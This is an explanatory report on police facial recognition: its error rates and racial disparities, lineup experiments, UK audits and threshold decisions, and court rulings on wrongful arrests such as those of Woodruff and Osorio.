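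In one case, the researchers randomly gave the lookalikes confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most like the robber, but did not choose it significantly more often. In the other case, the researchers randomly assigned each lookalike a background. Among the 84 participants who chose somebody, 51 percent chose the man said to have convictions for similar crimes, compared with 23 percent for the man said to have served in the Coast Guard. None of the three lookalikes was the robber in either case, but 74 percent of participants accused somebody in the first and 57 percent in the second.

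The two cases are not directly comparable because all the men in the first were white and all those in the second were Black, so race may have affected the results. Most participants also did badly on an attention check. Still, the effect of a criminal record is a concern for police searches, because a gallery of booking photos consists of people police have arrested before.

Expertise may not prevent this kind of bias. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which researchers shuffled fingerprint search results before giving them to professional examiners. The examiners were more likely to declare the top print a match, whether or not it was correct.

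### The lineup experiment

In a July 2026 experiment, Argueta and colleagues tested what happens when a face search returns an innocent person and police put that person in a photo lineup. They used police booking photos of Black men, the largest group in their collection. They chose eight men to play the culprits and built galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. For each culprit, they excluded his own photos, searched each gallery with a photo of him and took the top-ranked stranger.

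Each lineup contained six photos. In most lineups, one photo showed the stranger from one of the three galleries. In the others, a different photo of the culprit took its place. The other five photos, known as fillers, were the same in every lineup for that culprit. They showed men who ranked 21st to 25th in similarity to him in the 5,000-image gallery, who looked somewhat like him but were not his closest lookalikes.

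The witnesses were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame, who each saw six lineups. Before each lineup, they studied a photo of the culprit and sorted eight more photos into those that showed him and those that did not. They had to sort all eight correctly before continuing, which usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they saw the lineup photos one at a time and said whether each showed the man they remembered. They could change their choice but not look at an earlier photo again.

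The table shows the results for lineups without the culprit, where the right answer was to pick nobody. The similarity figures are the software's average scores for the culprit and the stranger.

| Gallery size | Similarity | Picked the stranger | Picked a filler | Correctly picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| About 24,000 | 0.41 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

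With the largest gallery, witnesses picked the innocent stranger more than twice as often as with either of the smaller ones. They also picked the stranger more than twice as often as the average filler, whom they picked in about 8.5 percent of these trials. The stranger received almost a third of the mistaken choices, while an innocent suspect in a fair lineup of six should receive about a sixth.

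Mistaken picks of the stranger account for only part of the fall in correct rejections. Witnesses also picked fillers eight to ten percentage points more often, although this increase was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that the researchers tested the largest gallery only in the second half of the study, after replacing two of the culprits. The new culprits' faces may have been harder to remember.

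The findings on confidence are weaker. Witnesses who picked someone from a lineup without the culprit rated their confidence at an average of 5.8 out of 10 for the smallest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest. Only the difference between the largest and middle galleries was statistically significant. These averages include witnesses who picked a filler, so they do not show how confident people were when they picked the stranger. Witnesses who picked either the culprit or a filler from a lineup that included the culprit averaged 7.5.

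The study used only eight culprits, and six of them appeared in the lineups for the largest gallery. One or two unusually good lookalikes could have had a large effect on the results. The witnesses had also studied several clear photos, whereas a real witness may have seen the culprit briefly and under stress. An experiment with staged crimes would give a better estimate of how often real witnesses make this mistake.

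Police galleries are far larger than those in the experiment. The one Michigan searched in Robert Williams's case had about 49 million images, some 2,000 times as many as the largest one tested. Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger at that size. In practice, an examiner often chooses from the list of candidates instead of taking the top-ranked face. The researchers doubt that this would solve the problem, since all the leading candidates look more like the culprit as the gallery grows, but they did not test whether it would.

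### Why the lineup is not independent evidence

A lineup is most useful when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as a fingerprint or a car at the scene. An innocent suspect then has no reason to look like the culprit, so it would be a surprising coincidence if a witness picked that person. After a face search, as in the cases of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, a mistaken pick is much less surprising, because the software selected the suspect for resembling the culprit.

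The experiment gives a rough idea of how much this weakens the evidence. When the culprit was in the lineup, witnesses picked him 54.9 percent of the time. Suppose a search has a 50 percent chance of finding the right person. If witnesses pick an innocent suspect 8.2 percent of the time, as with the smallest gallery, a suspect they pick has an 87 percent chance of being the culprit. At the 20.2 percent rate for the largest gallery, the chance is 73 percent. If an innocent suspect looked so much like the culprit that witnesses picked him as often as the culprit, the chance would stay at 50 percent.

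### Recognising faces of another race

People tend to find it harder to tell apart faces of a race they have less experience with, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2022 analysis of earlier studies that confirms it. Research cited by White and colleagues in their study of candidate lists shows that the effect also occurs when people compare photos side by side, so it can affect reviewers as well as witnesses who rely on memory.

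A Notre Dame study of 4,000 people, which the university announced in July 2026, found that accuracy in recognizing faces depended on the viewer's race and natural ability and on the race of the face. The Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* describes the study but does not report the size of these effects.

The gallery can hide or reverse the effect. In the passport experiment, participants were right on 52.3 percent of lists for non-white applicants and 48.1 percent for white applicants. White and colleagues suggest that because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, the software had more white faces to search and could find closer lookalikes for white applicants.

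The other-race effect could add to the software's errors. If software produces more false positives for Black people and a white reviewer finds Black faces harder to tell apart, the reviewer will be worse at catching errors in the cases where the software makes more of them. More representative training data might reduce how many false matches reach the reviewer, but it would not improve the reviewer's ability to spot those that remain. The lineup experiment cannot show how large this combined effect is, because it used only photos of Black men and did not record the students' race.

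### Safeguards for reviewers and witnesses

The experiments support using specialist reviewers. White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by their scores on realistic candidate lists, since ability varies greatly and does not follow from experience. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes and colleagues, 2025) found that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams did better than untrained people at comparing masked and unmasked faces. The case for training existing staff is weaker. Stewart and Kukucka describe the benefits as small and inconsistent.

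Reviewers should also make their own judgement before they see the software's. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that combining one examiner's answers with the best algorithm's gave perfect accuracy on one test, better than either achieved alone. The examiner and the algorithm had judged the faces separately, so the examiner could not have followed the algorithm.

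In a police search, the reviewer cannot be fully independent because the software chooses the candidates. Stewart and Kukucka suggest shuffling the list and hiding scores and criminal records, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. A second reviewer would then check the result without knowing the first one's choice. They also propose adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who died before it, so police would know that choosing one was a mistake. Experiments on bias support hiding irrelevant information, but Stewart and Kukucka did not test whether these changes would reduce errors in police searches.

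The best-supported safeguard for lineups is to require other evidence against a suspect before holding one. The American Psychological Association recommends this for lineups in general, and Indiana now requires it after face searches. The other evidence must not depend on the suspect's appearance, because a second officer who thinks the two faces look alike would only be repeating the comparison.

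Changes to the lineup itself are less certain to help. Argueta and colleagues noticed that students relied heavily on hairstyles, and suggest testing whether a practice lineup or instructions to focus on stable features would reduce mistakes. They also recommend using a photo taken as close as possible to the date of the crime. It is unknown whether showing all the photos at once would change the effect of gallery size.

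Police could also choose fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. An innocent suspect would then stand out less, but witnesses might find it harder to recognise a guilty one. Even if all six people in a lineup looked equally like the culprit, witnesses who chose mistakenly would still pick an innocent suspect about one time in six.

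## Records and audits of systems in use

Records of real operations can show how often police use face recognition, which settings they choose and whom they scan. Laboratory tests cannot measure any of this, and case reports cover only the few errors that become public. Britain has some of the most detailed records, though some of the most useful figures come from internal documents that journalists saw.

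### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software searching the Police National Database was biased. The National Physical Laboratory had reviewed it for the Home Office and found that it suggested more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK, ordered a higher threshold for suggesting matches, but police chiefs reversed the decision the following month. Wilding and Boffey, who saw the council's documents, report that the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent, and that forces had complained about getting fewer leads.

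The software and its training data stayed the same, so a large part of the difference between groups depended on a setting that police could change. The council's documents acknowledged that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and gender. They also described a drawback, which was that about 420 in every 1,000 searches would previously have returned at least one face but now returned none.

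Whether that loss was justified depends on how many of those 420 searches had found the right person. In the laboratory's later test on clear photos, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 removed nearly all the false positives and lost only about 2 percent of the people who were in the gallery. On that evidence, most of the lost results would have shown the wrong person. But blurred camera stills tend to give true matches lower scores, so police probably lost more correct results than the test suggests.

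Forces could have settled the question by following up a sample of the results that the higher threshold removed. If one in ten of the 420 searches had found the culprit, for example, the higher threshold would have removed 42 useful leads and 378 lists made up entirely of innocent people. Without such a follow-up, a fall in "investigative leads" could mean that police were missing offenders or that they were no longer looking at the wrong people.

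In their defence, the forces said that "a once effective tactic" had begun to return "results of limited benefit". The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers carefully review the results before anyone takes further action. In its summary of the laboratory's test, it also expressed confidence that training and established procedures protect the public from the bias. These safeguards depend on people catching the software's errors, but people often failed to do so in experiments, and a lower threshold gives them more errors to catch.

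Pete Fussey, a professor who used to review the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time. Officers who are checking the alibi of someone wrongly matched have less time to look for the offender, so this objection should matter even to people who care only about catching offenders.

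The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found that women had more false positives than men and that performance varied between racial groups, although a new version of the software returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one.

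### What the police inspectorate found

After the laboratory's results came out, the Home Office asked HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales, to examine how police use retrospective searches. The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the report found that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026 and that 74 percent of them returned at least one possible match. By comparison, Wilding and Boffey put the number of searches of the Police National Database between 2018 and 2024 at just over half a million.

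About 216,000 searches therefore returned a possible match, but this is not the number of culprits police found, because a search counts even if everyone on the list is the wrong person. The increase from 56 percent in 2024 is also hard to interpret. It could reflect a lower threshold, a larger gallery or better probe images, or the two figures may cover different sets of searches.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted confirmed results and found 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or about 2 percent. Of these, 57 came from the Police National Database and 24 from a separate database of child abuse images. The review relied on evidence of matches, so poor record-keeping could have hidden some successes. Even so, 2 percent is too far below the English figure of 74 percent for that figure to be read as a success rate. Police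 Scotland had no specific policy on retrospective facial searches.

The inspectors' findings about staff are more relevant to wrongful arrests. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some made too few other enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took "inappropriate investigative action".

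These findings undermine the assurance that training and procedures protect people from the software's bias. They do not show how often those safeguards fail, because "a small number of cases" is not a rate. Even if officers relied too heavily on only one in every 1,000 searches that returned a face, that would affect about 216 investigations a year.

Inspectors also found users uploading unsuitable probe images, including blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. American police made the same mistake in the Robert Williams case, and a more balanced training set would not correct it. Forces had also kept custody photos they should have deleted, so people who should no longer have been in the gallery were still at risk of a false match.

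Police did not always log their searches. Someone could become a suspect without any record of why, and a defence lawyer or inspector would have nothing to check. Missing logs also make every statistic in this area less reliable, including the total number of searches.

Ben Russell, the NPCC's facial recognition lead, welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said the police were committed to using it responsibly. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the finding about investigators "alarming" and said the practice increased the risk of innocent people being arrested in towns they had never visited.

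### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO reached similar conclusions by auditing whether police forces comply with data protection law, which requires them to keep personal information accurate and secure and to use it fairly. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that the regulator found mixed compliance in a sample of forces and published its findings in August 2026.

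Police forces complied better when using live facial recognition than when running retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO wanted better senior oversight and training, and clearer records of where images came from and who received them. It also told forces to check their systems' accuracy and reduce the risk of bias.

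The difference may exist because the public can see live use. Police put up signs, and people know when they have been stopped. Someone whose custody photo appears on a candidate list usually doesn't know, so they cannot complain. Retrospective searches may therefore need stricter record-keeping than live scanning, although the audits found that record-keeping was stricter for live scanning.

Internal checks can work. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that Essex Police had paused its live deployments before the auditors arrived, because the force had identified possible problems with accuracy and bias. In the case of the database threshold, by contrast, police found a problem and a remedy but then gave up the remedy.

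This kind of audit does not measure how often the software is wrong. A force could keep perfect records and still use a product with a high false positive rate for Black women. Published summaries can also be too vague to be much use. Computer Weekly noted that the summary of an earlier ICO audit of South Wales and Gwent Police listed the priority of each recommendation but not the specific problem it addressed.

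### The record of live facial recognition

Live systems are much better documented, and police report low error rates. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers September 2024 to September 2025, when deployments in London led to 962 arrests. In that period the force scanned more than three million faces and recorded the ten false alerts mentioned earlier.

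The Metropolitan Police then mounted cameras in fixed positions in Croydon, south London, for six months. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the force counted a single false alert but did not release its full evaluation. The table compares these results with those of trials by British Transport Police at London stations (Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026) and in Western Australia (Bot Mutiny).

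| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | 10 | Over 300,000 | 962 |
| Croydon pilot, 2025–26 | Almost 500,000 | 1 | Almost 500,000 | Over 170 |
| British Transport Police pilot | Over 330,000 | 1 | Over 330,000 | – |
| Western Australia, five months | 1,380,882 | 9 | About 153,000 | 122 |

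The British Transport Police pilot had about the same false alert rate as the Metropolitan Police. Its only alert at the stations was wrong, compared with about one in 200 alerts in the Metropolitan Police's deployments. One alert is too few to draw conclusions about the software, but the contrast illustrates how much the share of wrong alerts depends on whether anyone on the watchlist walks past.

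Police supply all these figures, and outsiders have disputed some of them. Civil Liberties Australia objects to how police in Western Australia calculated their error rate. The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5 percent compared with the same period a year earlier. The cameras may have had nothing to do with this, and a comparison with similar areas without cameras would be better evidence.

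#### Who set off the false alerts

Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people. In the BBC's "No arrests from false facial recognition alerts", the force called this "a very small sample size" and said any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant.

The result is hard to attribute to chance, even with only ten alerts. In Mansfield's street test, Black volunteers made roughly 30 percent of the walks. If 30 percent of the people scanned here were Black, and everyone was equally likely to set off a false alert, the chance that at least eight of ten alerts would involve Black people is about 0.16 percent. That chance reaches 5 percent only if about half of those scanned were Black. These figures assume that the ten alerts were independent, which would be wrong if one person set off several.

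Even if chance does not explain the imbalance, the software may not be the only cause. Most false matches are between people of the same ethnicity, so if a large share of the people on the watchlist were Black, Black passers-by would set off more false alerts even if the software had the same false match rate for every group. An analyst would need to know the racial make-up of the crowds, the watchlists and the false alerts to separate these explanations.

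As with Rite Aid's stores, people in the neighbourhoods that police scan most would face more false alerts even if the software treated every group alike. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, argued in a report that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026).

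#### The stop of Shaun Thompson

In 2024, live facial recognition cameras in London matched Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, to his brother. Thompson says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. They did not arrest him. He took the Metropolitan Police to court, and the force announced in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that it had won.

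Thompson is Black, so a count by race would include his stop among the false alerts for Black people. But brothers often look alike in every ethnic group. Training a model on equal numbers of Black and white people would not necessarily help it tell siblings apart, since the training set might contain very few of them. Developers could collect photos of relatives, or police could raise the match threshold and accept more missed matches. Neither would remove the problem entirely, because photos of two relatives sometimes look more alike than photos of the same person taken years apart.

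The software's only part in this error was to issue the alert, and the length of the stop depended on the officers. The published statistics count one false alert whether officers dismiss a passer-by after a glance or detain him for half an hour.

### Whom officers choose to scan

Police in South Wales can photograph a person with a phone and use software to compare the face with custody photos. Officers, rather than the software, choose whom to scan. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports figures that Big Brother Watch obtained through a freedom of information request. In 2025, officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, including two under ten. People from ethnic minorities made up 24 percent of those scanned but about 7 percent of the local population.

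Members of ethnic minorities were therefore about four times as likely as white people to be scanned. They made up 11 percent of the people arrested in the area, so relative to arrests, officers scanned them about two and a half times as often as white people. This second comparison addresses the argument, often made by police, that population is the wrong baseline because they deal mainly with suspects.

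The numbers are small, and officers mainly scan people whose identity they doubt. These people may differ from those they arrest. The force said the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach. Laboratory tests could not have found this disparity in who gets scanned, and better training data would not reduce it. If the software also makes more false matches for some minorities, the two effects multiply. A group that officers scan four times as often and that has twice the false positive rate per scan would have eight times as many false matches per head.

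### Records from the United States

American records are much thinner, and most of the evidence on systems in use comes from single agencies or from comparisons between cities.

Detroit police, who made three of the known wrongful arrests, have run fewer face searches since 2023, and their settlement with Robert Williams now restricts how they use the results. Fewer searches mean fewer chances for the software to pick out an innocent person, but each search has become safer only if the number of wrong leads has fallen faster than the number of searches.

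US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the Mobile Fortify phone app to identify people in the street. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes testimony from a US Customs and Border Protection official about a woman whom officers had detained during a raid. The app returned two different names for her, both wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* places the raid in Oregon in about October 2025.

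Two different names for one face should have alerted the officers to a problem, since at most one could be right. But ICE has described the app's results as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. An officer who accepted that description after a single scan would have had no reason to scan the face again and would have missed the contradiction.

In EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), civil society groups wrote that agents could apparently rely on a match from the app even when other evidence contradicted it, and that people could not refuse a scan. They also argued that using the app mainly on people of colour "virtually guarantees" misidentifications. Any system will make some errors if officers use it often enough, and taking photos in the street probably makes errors more common. But one documented case cannot show how often the app is wrong.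 To measure that, the agency would have to publish the number of scans and check a sample of the results against reliable identity documents.

#### Arrest rates in cities that use facial recognition

In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), Thaddeus Johnson, Natasha Johnson and colleagues compared US cities and found that police use of facial recognition was associated with a larger gap between Black and white arrest rates. Such comparisons can reveal effects that are not visible in individual cases, such as a general change in whom police investigate.

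Comparing arrests by police departments that use facial recognition with arrests by those that do not cannot show that the software caused a gap between them. Departments choose whether to buy facial recognition, and those that do may also patrol differently or buy other surveillance tools. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Ordinary arrest totals also do not record whether a face search played a part or whether the person arrested was innocent.

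Any direct effect of face searches on arrest rates must also be limited. If police in a city made 20,000 arrests a year and ran 200 face searches, total arrests would rise by only 1 percent even if every search led to an extra arrest. A large difference in arrest rates between cities therefore probably has other causes, unless police run far more searches than they disclose.

### What police do not count

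According to NPCC documents, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the Police National Database as of November 2025. Such arrests may have gone unreported. If a force does not log a search, nobody can later connect it to an arrest. Officers may also consider the arrest of an innocent person justified because they had grounds for suspicion at the time.

At least two British cases, including Choudhury's, have since weakened that assurance. Big Brother Watch's *The Conservatives forget civil liberties in their call to mandate facial recognition* mentions another, in which a former roofer stood trial for stealing £300 worth of IKEA furniture after a facial recognition error. By the time a prosecution reaches court, several people have had a chance to notice such a mistake.

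Nobody knows how many people police have questioned and released after a false match. Wilding and Boffey suggest that thousands of suspects may have been misidentified since 2018, which is plausible given the number of searches. But a wrong face on a candidate list harms nobody if the reviewer rejects it. The harm begins when an officer contacts the person, searches their home or asks their employer about them, and there are no published figures on how often this happens.

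Police also cannot count the wanted people whom a live system fails to recognise, because nobody knows that they walked past. Only a test with volunteers can measure these misses. Investigations often reveal false positives, however, so a force could record the threshold, the chosen candidate and their ethnicity for each search, and whether further enquiries confirmed or cleared them. Dividing the number of people cleared by the number investigated would give an error rate for real leads in each ethnic group. If forces kept similar records for tips from the public, they could compare how often face searches and tips lead them to innocent people.

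## Court rulings and settlements

Courts have only begun to decide how police may use the results of a facial recognition search. The rulings so far are narrow, and some leave important questions open because the parties did not raise them.

### Whether a match alone can justify an arrest

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a Texas driving licence that was probably also fake. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through facial recognition software. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the search returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. At most one of them could have been the man at the bank, so the result was a reason to investigate further. According to Osorio's lawsuit, Kilmer didn't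 investigate further, although Osorio and the man in the picture had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair.

Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and on 6 November 2026 Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech quotes the judge as writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

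Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. To show that a right is clearly established, the person suing usually has to point to an earlier case with similar facts, which is hard for the first people harmed by a new technology. Meredith nevertheless refused Kilmer immunity at this stage.

The case is at an early stage. When deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit, a US judge assumes its factual allegations are true, so Meredith has not found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may be able to claim immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. CaraComp also cautions that this is one court's decision and that rules differ between states.

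#### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

Fifteen months earlier, Porcha Woodruff had lost a similar case against the Detroit detective LaShauntia Oliver. The main difference was that the carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a photo lineup, so Oliver had evidence beyond the facial recognition match when she applied for a warrant.

According to Judge Judith Levy's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025), the facial recognition search returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff from these and two colleagues approved the choice, but the court had no evidence of how the investigator made it. The woman in the probe image wore a hat that hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. Levy identifies the lineup photo as a booking photo from 2015, whereas Argueta and colleagues describe it as a driving-licence photo.

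Because a magistrate had approved the warrant, Woodruff had to prove that Oliver had misled the magistrate, knowingly or recklessly, about something that mattered. Her lawyer pointed to three omissions:

- The lineup photo was eight years old. Levy found no sign that Oliver knew this, since another detective had prepared the lineup.
- Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, and Oliver had seen none on the woman in the video. Levy thought that leaving this out might have been negligent. But she held that it was not material, because the tattoo could have been small, faded or out of view, and that Woodruff had not shown it to be deliberate or reckless.
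- Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Oliver did not know this when she applied for the warrant.

Woodruff's lawyer also argued that police would have discovered the pregnancy if they had driven fifteen minutes to her house. Levy replied that a court judges a warrant by what the application contained, and that the lawyer had cited no law requiring an officer who knew of no evidence of innocence to investigate further. This approach gives police little legal incentive to check a match, because an officer who finds contrary evidence and omits it from the application may be liable, while one who never looks has nothing to omit. Robert Dillon's case may be stronger than Woodruff's because he alleges that the officer knew about the phone call and the licence-plate check and mentioned neither.

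Levy called Woodruff's arrest "troubling for many reasons" but did not decide whether the face search had made the lineup unreliable. The ACLU, which was not a party to the case, had argued in a brief that it had. At a hearing in April 2025, Woodruff's side said it was not adopting that argument, and US courts usually decide only the points that the parties themselves raise. Levy still called the ACLU's points compelling, including that a lack of diverse faces in training data may cause errors. She added that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity even if the argument had succeeded, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned Oliver.

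The rulings in Kentucky and Michigan are therefore compatible. Meredith's reasoning covers arrests based on a match alone, but in about half of the known US cases a witness had also picked the innocent person from a lineup. Police could try to satisfy the Kentucky ruling by holding a lineup. Courts still have to decide whether a lineup counts as corroboration when the software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit. The experiment by Argueta and colleagues suggests that such a lineup should carry much less weight than an ordinary one.

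Meredith's ruling may make immunity harder to claim. Levy quoted a rule that judges can look to decisions of courts within their own federal circuit when deciding whether a right is clearly established, and Kentucky and Michigan are in the same circuit. Someone arrested in either state after the Osorio decision could argue that it gave officers notice not to rely on a match alone. Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, told Insurance Journal (2025) that he planned to appeal.

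### What a settlement can change

Robert Williams sued Detroit, its police chief and the detective in his case in April 2021. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* summarises two of his claims, that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application and that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time. Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to restrict how its police use face recognition.

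Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone based only on a face search, or only on a face search followed by a lineup. They may put a person identified by a search in a lineup only if they have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city agreed to train officers in the risks of the technology and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

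The restriction on lineups may prevent more wrongful arrests than the restriction on arrests, because it applies before a witness sees the lookalike's face. Under it, police would have needed other evidence before showing witnesses photos of Williams in 2019 or Woodruff in 2023. Its effect depends on whether officers insist on evidence unrelated to the suspect's appearance.

The settlement probably gave Williams more than a favourable verdict would have, because a jury could have awarded him money but would not have set rules for lineups. The agreement also addresses the problem that Levy left undecided in Woodruff's case. But it binds only Detroit, so a person arrested elsewhere cannot rely on it in court.

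Settlements can also prevent courts from developing the law. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2019, also sued the city. *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, reports that the detective claimed qualified immunity, but the defendants withdrew their request for a ruling in March 2024 and the case settled that August. People arrested later could have cited a ruling against the detective. It would have come too late to help Woodruff, because the right had to be clearly established when police sought the warrant for her arrest in 2023. According to Insurance Journal, Detroit offered to settle with Woodruff too, but they did not reach an agreement before she lost. The court awarded her nothing, while Williams received $300,000, although both were arrested after a poor probe image and a lineup.

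### Whether police must check for bias

British courts have considered whether police may use live facial recognition, and on what conditions. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. He took the force to court and lost, but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020.

One of his successful arguments relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to properly consider the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality. South Wales Police had never checked, itself or through an independent test, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court considered this understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not pass their duty on to a supplier.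 It also held that having an officer check each match was not enough, because people make mistakes too.

The court found that the police had broken the law by failing to check whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased. The police did not necessarily need the training data to comply, since testing the software's errors would show its effect on each group more directly. Mansfield's 2023 test was the kind of check the court found the police had not done.

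The court also found the force's rules too vague about who could go on a watchlist and where officers could use the cameras. But Ball (2026) points out in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* that the court accepted that a police policy could in principle provide a sufficient legal basis. Forces could therefore keep using the cameras without a new law if they improved their policies.

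#### The challenge to London's policy

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's improved policy on live facial recognition, arguing that it still gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the technology and whom to look for. The High Court rejected their claim in April 2026.

The policy allows police to use the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events or important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. According to Inforrm, a media law blog, police identify crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons, scoring each one using three years of crime data, and selecting those in the top quarter for the local police command. They may also consider "operational experience", which the claimants considered too subjective. The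 judges understood this to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, not an officer's hunch, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026).

Clear rules can still affect groups unequally, for example if hotspots are more common in areas with large ethnic minority populations. Thompson and Carlo raised this concern but did not claim a breach of the equality duty. The court called the discrimination argument "no more than faintly asserted". The law firm CMS reports that the judges indicated a discrimination challenge with proper evidence might succeed. The racial imbalance in the force's false alerts would be relevant to such a challenge, but it would not be enough without records of who passed the cameras and who was on the watchlists.

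The judgment left several other questions open:

- Thompson and Carlo did not ask the court to decide whether the policy was proportionate, so it ruled only on whether the rules were clear enough.
- The court did not decide whether police had wrongly reused watchlists at different locations, because the claimants had not properly raised the issue.
- It declined to consider how the policy might apply to permanent cameras such as those in Croydon, calling this speculation.
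- It judged a policy that police adopted in September 2024, almost seven months after officers stopped Thompson. The ruling therefore says little about whether they handled that stop properly.

Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Ball that the court's approach was legally defensible but left campaigners with nowhere to raise broader concerns about race and mass surveillance. The court regarded those issues as policy choices for others to make, and Parliament has not passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. After the judgment, Thompson said he intended to appeal.

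A legal challenge over the Police National Database could be a harder test of the equality duty than either case. South Wales Police had not looked for bias, but police chiefs knew the database software was biased when they reversed the higher threshold in 2024. Because the duty requires proper consideration rather than a particular result, police would probably have to show that they had seriously weighed the harm to the affected groups against the leads they expected to lose.

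### Whether a defendant can see how the match was made

Defendants may need details of a facial recognition search to show that police focused on the wrong suspect. Francisco Arteaga requested these details after New Jersey prosecutors charged him with robbery. The trial judge refused, but a state appeals court reversed that decision (Mawla, 2023).

The appeals court ordered prosecutors to provide all 13 items Arteaga had asked for, including the original and edited probe images, the candidate list with its scores, the software's error rates and source code, details of the gallery, and the analyst's notes and qualifications. The list did not include the model's training data, which an expert for the defence said was critical for judging its reliability.

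Other defendants then asked for the same 13 items. In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *State v. Tybear Miles* that they were not automatically entitled to all of them, and that disclosure depends on the facts of each case (Fasciale, 2026).

Miles faces a murder charge over a 2021 shooting in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched video recorded two blocks away and recognised a man known as "Fat Daddy". Police ran a face search on a photo from that man's Instagram profile and obtained Miles's name. His sister and a former girlfriend later identified him in pictures from before the shooting, but nobody has identified him as the gunman. Prosecutors said the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial.

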